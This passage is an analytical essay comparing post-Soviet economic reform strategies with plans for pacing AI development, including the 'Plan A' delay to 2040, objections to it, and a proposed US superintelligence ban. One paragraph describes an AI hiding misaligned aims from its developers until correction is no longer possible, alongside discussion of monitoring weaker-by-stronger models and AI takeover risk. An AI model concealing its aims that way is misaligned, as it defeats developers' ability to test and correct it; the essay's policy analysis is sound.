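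The former Soviet republics had a similar problem with their shared currency. In 1992 each republic's central bank could issue credit in roubles. A republic with 5 percent of the zone's economy got all the new money it created but bore only about 5 percent of the inflation, so every central bank had reason to lend too much. The republics solved this by adopting separate currencies, most of them by the end of 1993. Countries cannot separate themselves from each other's AI in the same way, because a dangerous system built in one can harm people in all the others.

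This difference makes a fast transition easier to bring about than a slow one, since a fast transition needs no agreement, but it does not make a fast transition safer. Competition pushes each company beyond the speed it would choose alone, so there is little reason to expect the present pace to be the safest one. Advocates of speed also cannot assume that the protections that are supposed to follow will be adopted, because a company can win the race to build a system without having the power to make governments, rivals and customers adopt them.

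### Debt relief and the promise of membership

Central European governments also had a financial incentive from abroad to continue their reforms. In April 1991 the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed to halve what Poland owed them. It would cancel 30 percent of the debt at once and another 20 percent in 1994, provided Poland kept to its IMF programme. The debt was about $33 billion, so the second reduction was worth more than $6 billion. A finance minister facing demands for new subsidies could reply that granting them would cost the country far more than the subsidies themselves.

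The European Union offered a larger reward, which was membership. In 1993 it required applicants to have a stable democracy under the rule of law, a market economy able to compete, and the ability to apply EU law. Candidates then negotiated that law in about 30 chapters, and the European Commission published yearly reports on their progress. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first round of talks because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated its opponents. Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia caught up in time to join with Poland in 2004.

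The prospect of EU membership disciplined governments partly because the offer remained in place when governments changed. Each of Poland's seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997 faced much the same reward for continuing reform. An outside judge also decided whether a country had earned that reward. But the EU lost much of this influence once a country joined. Hungary's government weakened the courts and the independent media from 2010, and the EU did not withhold large sums until 2022. Part of the apparent success also reflects initial conditions, because the EU made its firmest offers to countries already doing well.

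AI developers have no equivalent of the EU to join, because nobody has completed the transition and could judge the applicants. The nearest substitute may be access to chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. If developers needed a licence to buy chips and had to pass an inspection each year to renew it, the licence would work somewhat like the European Commission's reports on applicant countries. A permanent licence would lose its influence once granted, as EU membership did.

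Smaller countries could receive an offer closer to the European one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. No larger power could make such an offer to the United States and China, so they would have to discipline each other.

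The lack of outside discipline makes a gradual plan more likely to stall and a fast one more likely to leave out the unpopular parts. It weakens the case for gradualism more, because a slow plan has to survive more elections.

### Danger in the middle or at the end

In Murphy and colleagues' model, partial reform does harm until the government closes the gap between free and controlled prices. Poland's reformers could therefore expect each further step to make the economy safer. AI differs because the most capable systems arrive last, and people may have the least control over them.

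Suppose the middle period of an AI transition lasts ten years with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and the final step carries a 20 percent risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 72 percent. Cutting the middle period to five years raises it to about 76 percent, but if hurrying also raises the risk of the final step from 20 to 24 percent, the whole gain disappears. These numbers are invented, but whenever the final step is much more dangerous than the years before it, taking slightly less care with that step can cancel the benefit of getting there much sooner.

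This difference favours slowing down near the end and matters much less for the earlier years. It fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause before launch better than it fits a uniformly slow transition. It also counts against treating the big bang as a model for the final step, because a government that freed prices too early could fight the resulting inflation the following year.

### What gradual progress can teach

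The economic case for gradualism depended on a first step that showed whether the reform worked. After Chinese villages divided their collective land, for example, officials could see the result in the next harvest without trusting the farmers' own reports.

Some AI dangers become visible in much the same way. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a company lays off its clerks, people can notice and respond. Kokotajlo worries mainly about failures that stay hidden. A capable system with the wrong aims might understand that its developers would correct it, and conceal those aims until it no longer needed to. The developers would then be unable to tell from its results whether it was safe.

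Suppose 20 percent of new systems are dangerous, and that safe systems always pass a test. If the test catches half of the dangerous ones, a system that passes still has an 11 percent chance of being dangerous. If it catches only one in ten, the chance is 18 percent, so developers have learned almost nothing from the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that people are losing some of their ability to follow what the models are doing. That makes dangerous systems harder to catch, so developers may learn less from another year of progress than they did from the last.

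Delay still has value if researchers use it to make hidden failures visible. Forethought says the most promising protections use weaker, trusted models to watch and train stronger ones, which works better when each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. Kokotajlo thinks three months would be far too little time to make superintelligence safe, and that even ten years of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough. He finds it plausible that large numbers of trustworthy AIs doing the research could succeed in a few years. But someone would first have to establish that those AIs were trustworthy, which is the same problem with a less dangerous system.

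Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, objects that it settles too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the opposite. Krier's objection is strongest for harms that people can see and correct, and very weak for a failure that kills the people who would have learned from it. There is therefore good reason to slow AI progress if the time is used to improve testing and control, but poor reason if developers simply release models and wait to see what goes wrong.

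### Starting early so that takeoff can be slow

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that the safest course was an early start followed by a slow takeoff. AI would reach roughly human ability sooner, then improve more slowly. Supporters argue that an early takeoff might be slower partly because few companies are at the frontier now, so they can agree on limits more easily than a larger group could later. Developers also have less spare computing power now than they may have in ten years, which limits how suddenly anyone can jump ahead.

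The plan also depends on the assumption that time during the takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments tend to act on dangers they can see. Suppose starting early removes twelve months of preparation and adds six months to the takeoff. Starting early then reduces the danger overall only if a month during the takeoff reduces it more than twice as much as a month before it.

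Nobody would enforce a slow takeoff. A company can bring the start forward by itself, but the speed of takeoff depends on the technology and on its rivals. By late 2026 the frontier included Chinese developers as well as American ones, and METR had found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Balcerowicz also started early, but he used the opportunity to pass laws that bound the government, such as the ban on central bank loans. The equivalent for AI would be to legislate limits on the takeoff while few companies are involved. Without such limits, an early start would not ensure a slow takeoff.

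Forethought expects the opposite for AI, with an earlier start going together with faster progress. If AI is hard to improve, it will arrive late and then advance slowly. AI could also speed up its own progress through better software and chip designs or more chip factories. Improving software is the fastest of these and probably the easiest to automate, so an early takeoff is more likely to depend on it.

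The note compares three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research by itself. It estimates that the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable with a date of 2035 than with 2027, and 55 to 90 percent more valuable than with 2045. These estimates exclude the risk that AI takes over, which would be lower on longer timelines, according to the note. An early date makes it more likely that a few people seize power, while a late one gives China and other authoritarian states more influence and adds years of danger before superintelligence. The estimates depend on political judgements, so a reader who expects China to have less influence could reasonably prefer 2045.

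Forethought's comparison is useful for deciding where to put effort, but it does not include a proposal for a delay or for who would enforce one. A government cannot get all the benefits of a naturally late takeoff by pausing, because a pause does not make AI harder to improve. Similarly, another country could not have acquired Uzbekistan's cotton and gold by copying its slow reforms. If chips pile up during a pause, the delayed takeoff may still be fast.

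### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, addresses that problem directly. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. Some of the text is by the same person who wrote the Astral Codex Ten post.

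The two governments would forbid AI from rapidly improving itself, and would raise a shared limit on its capabilities together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts until researchers had learned to make stronger systems safe. Almost everything else would go faster. Companies would build far more chips and spread AI across many countries. They would also publish everything about their systems except the model weights, Kokotajlo says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. The economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work.

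Under Plan A, therefore, AI capabilities would grow slowly but be deployed extremely fast. Citizens would receive a dividend to replace their wages, so they would not need new jobs as quickly as workers in Levy Yeyati's model. But governments would have to set up that dividend, tax the new wealth and supervise the data centres within a few years. Poland took years to reform its taxes and wage bargaining alone, in an economy that changed much more slowly.

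Each country would regulate its own companies, and inspectors from the other would check the results. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. This is one reason they don't want to wait longer. Another is that agreements weaken. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also make secret work easier over time.

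In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the plan would make a breakdown much more dangerous because it holds back software while computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes a runaway acceleration about five times faster. The table applies this estimate to an acceleration that would have taken a year in 2030.

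| Year the deal fails | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Increase in speed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100 | about 25 | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 | about 600 | less than a day |

Plan A relies on a threat to enforce the deal. The United States would build its new data centres in places such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in places such as Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland. Davidson doubts that either would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the United States from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. If a country hesitated for a few days, it might be too late to act.

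Dual-track pricing had a milder form of this weakness. Suppliers gave up the higher market price whenever they obeyed a delivery order, but the profit from breaking one never let a steel mill take over its competitors before the government could react. Under Plan A, the reward for breaking the rules grows each year, because there are more chips and more forbidden algorithms for the first violator to use.

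Davidson would begin by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed but would be reluctant to destroy existing ones. The drawbacks are that smaller systems may do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot read, and that software is easier to steal than hardware. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall. *Additional research for Plan A*, a response from the plan's supporters, accepts that limits on computing power might be easier to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and dangerous research, and track chips to catch violations.

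The political requirements are as demanding as the technical ones. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs an American president who can quickly compel the laboratories, negotiate inspections and commit the country for a decade. Poland's reforms survived frequent changes of government, but they were supported by the EU's offer. One of the planners concedes in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that countries would mostly have to handle disputes case by case. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would stop whoever sets the ceiling from creating scarcity for private gain, a problem similar to the one Hellman described.

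The planners put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would be easier to start, and other governments could see whether inspections work before relying on them for their security.

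### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed domestic legislation in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing anything. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

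The bill slows capability growth and speeds up the creation of a regulator, whereas Russia privatised its industry first and tried to build a securities regulator afterwards. AI companies would also have a reason to want the department running quickly, since their work would have to wait for it. But the pause has no fixed end, so a department that was short of staff, or that answered to opponents of AI, could prolong it by never finishing the rules. Controls meant to protect the public can last a long time, as Ukraine's gas price controls did. A deadline for the rules would reduce this risk, but if the pause ended automatically at the deadline, companies would have an incentive to obstruct the department until then.

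The definitions may cover more than the sponsors intend. The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people or to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, notes that the sponsors said in September that current models could automate research. If they can, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use, although Casar has said it would not pause all AI. A government that withdraws a widely used technology has to deal with the people who depend on it, a problem that a pause on new models mostly avoids.

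The federal government could enforce the pause only within the United States. The bill directs it to seek agreements that ban superintelligence everywhere, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry oppose a pause without an international deal. Their objection is weaker if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends on American progress than if Chinese companies can continue on their own. A permanent ban would also prolong the intermediate condition indefinitely, including its state risk from cyberattacks.

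Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass in what was then a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. That month Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and he thought some Republicans might support it.

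A narrower ban would slow the process that METR found at Anthropic while leaving companies free to deploy existing models. It would be hard to enforce without inspectors inside the laboratories, because a regulator would have to repeat METR's review at companies that had not volunteered for one.
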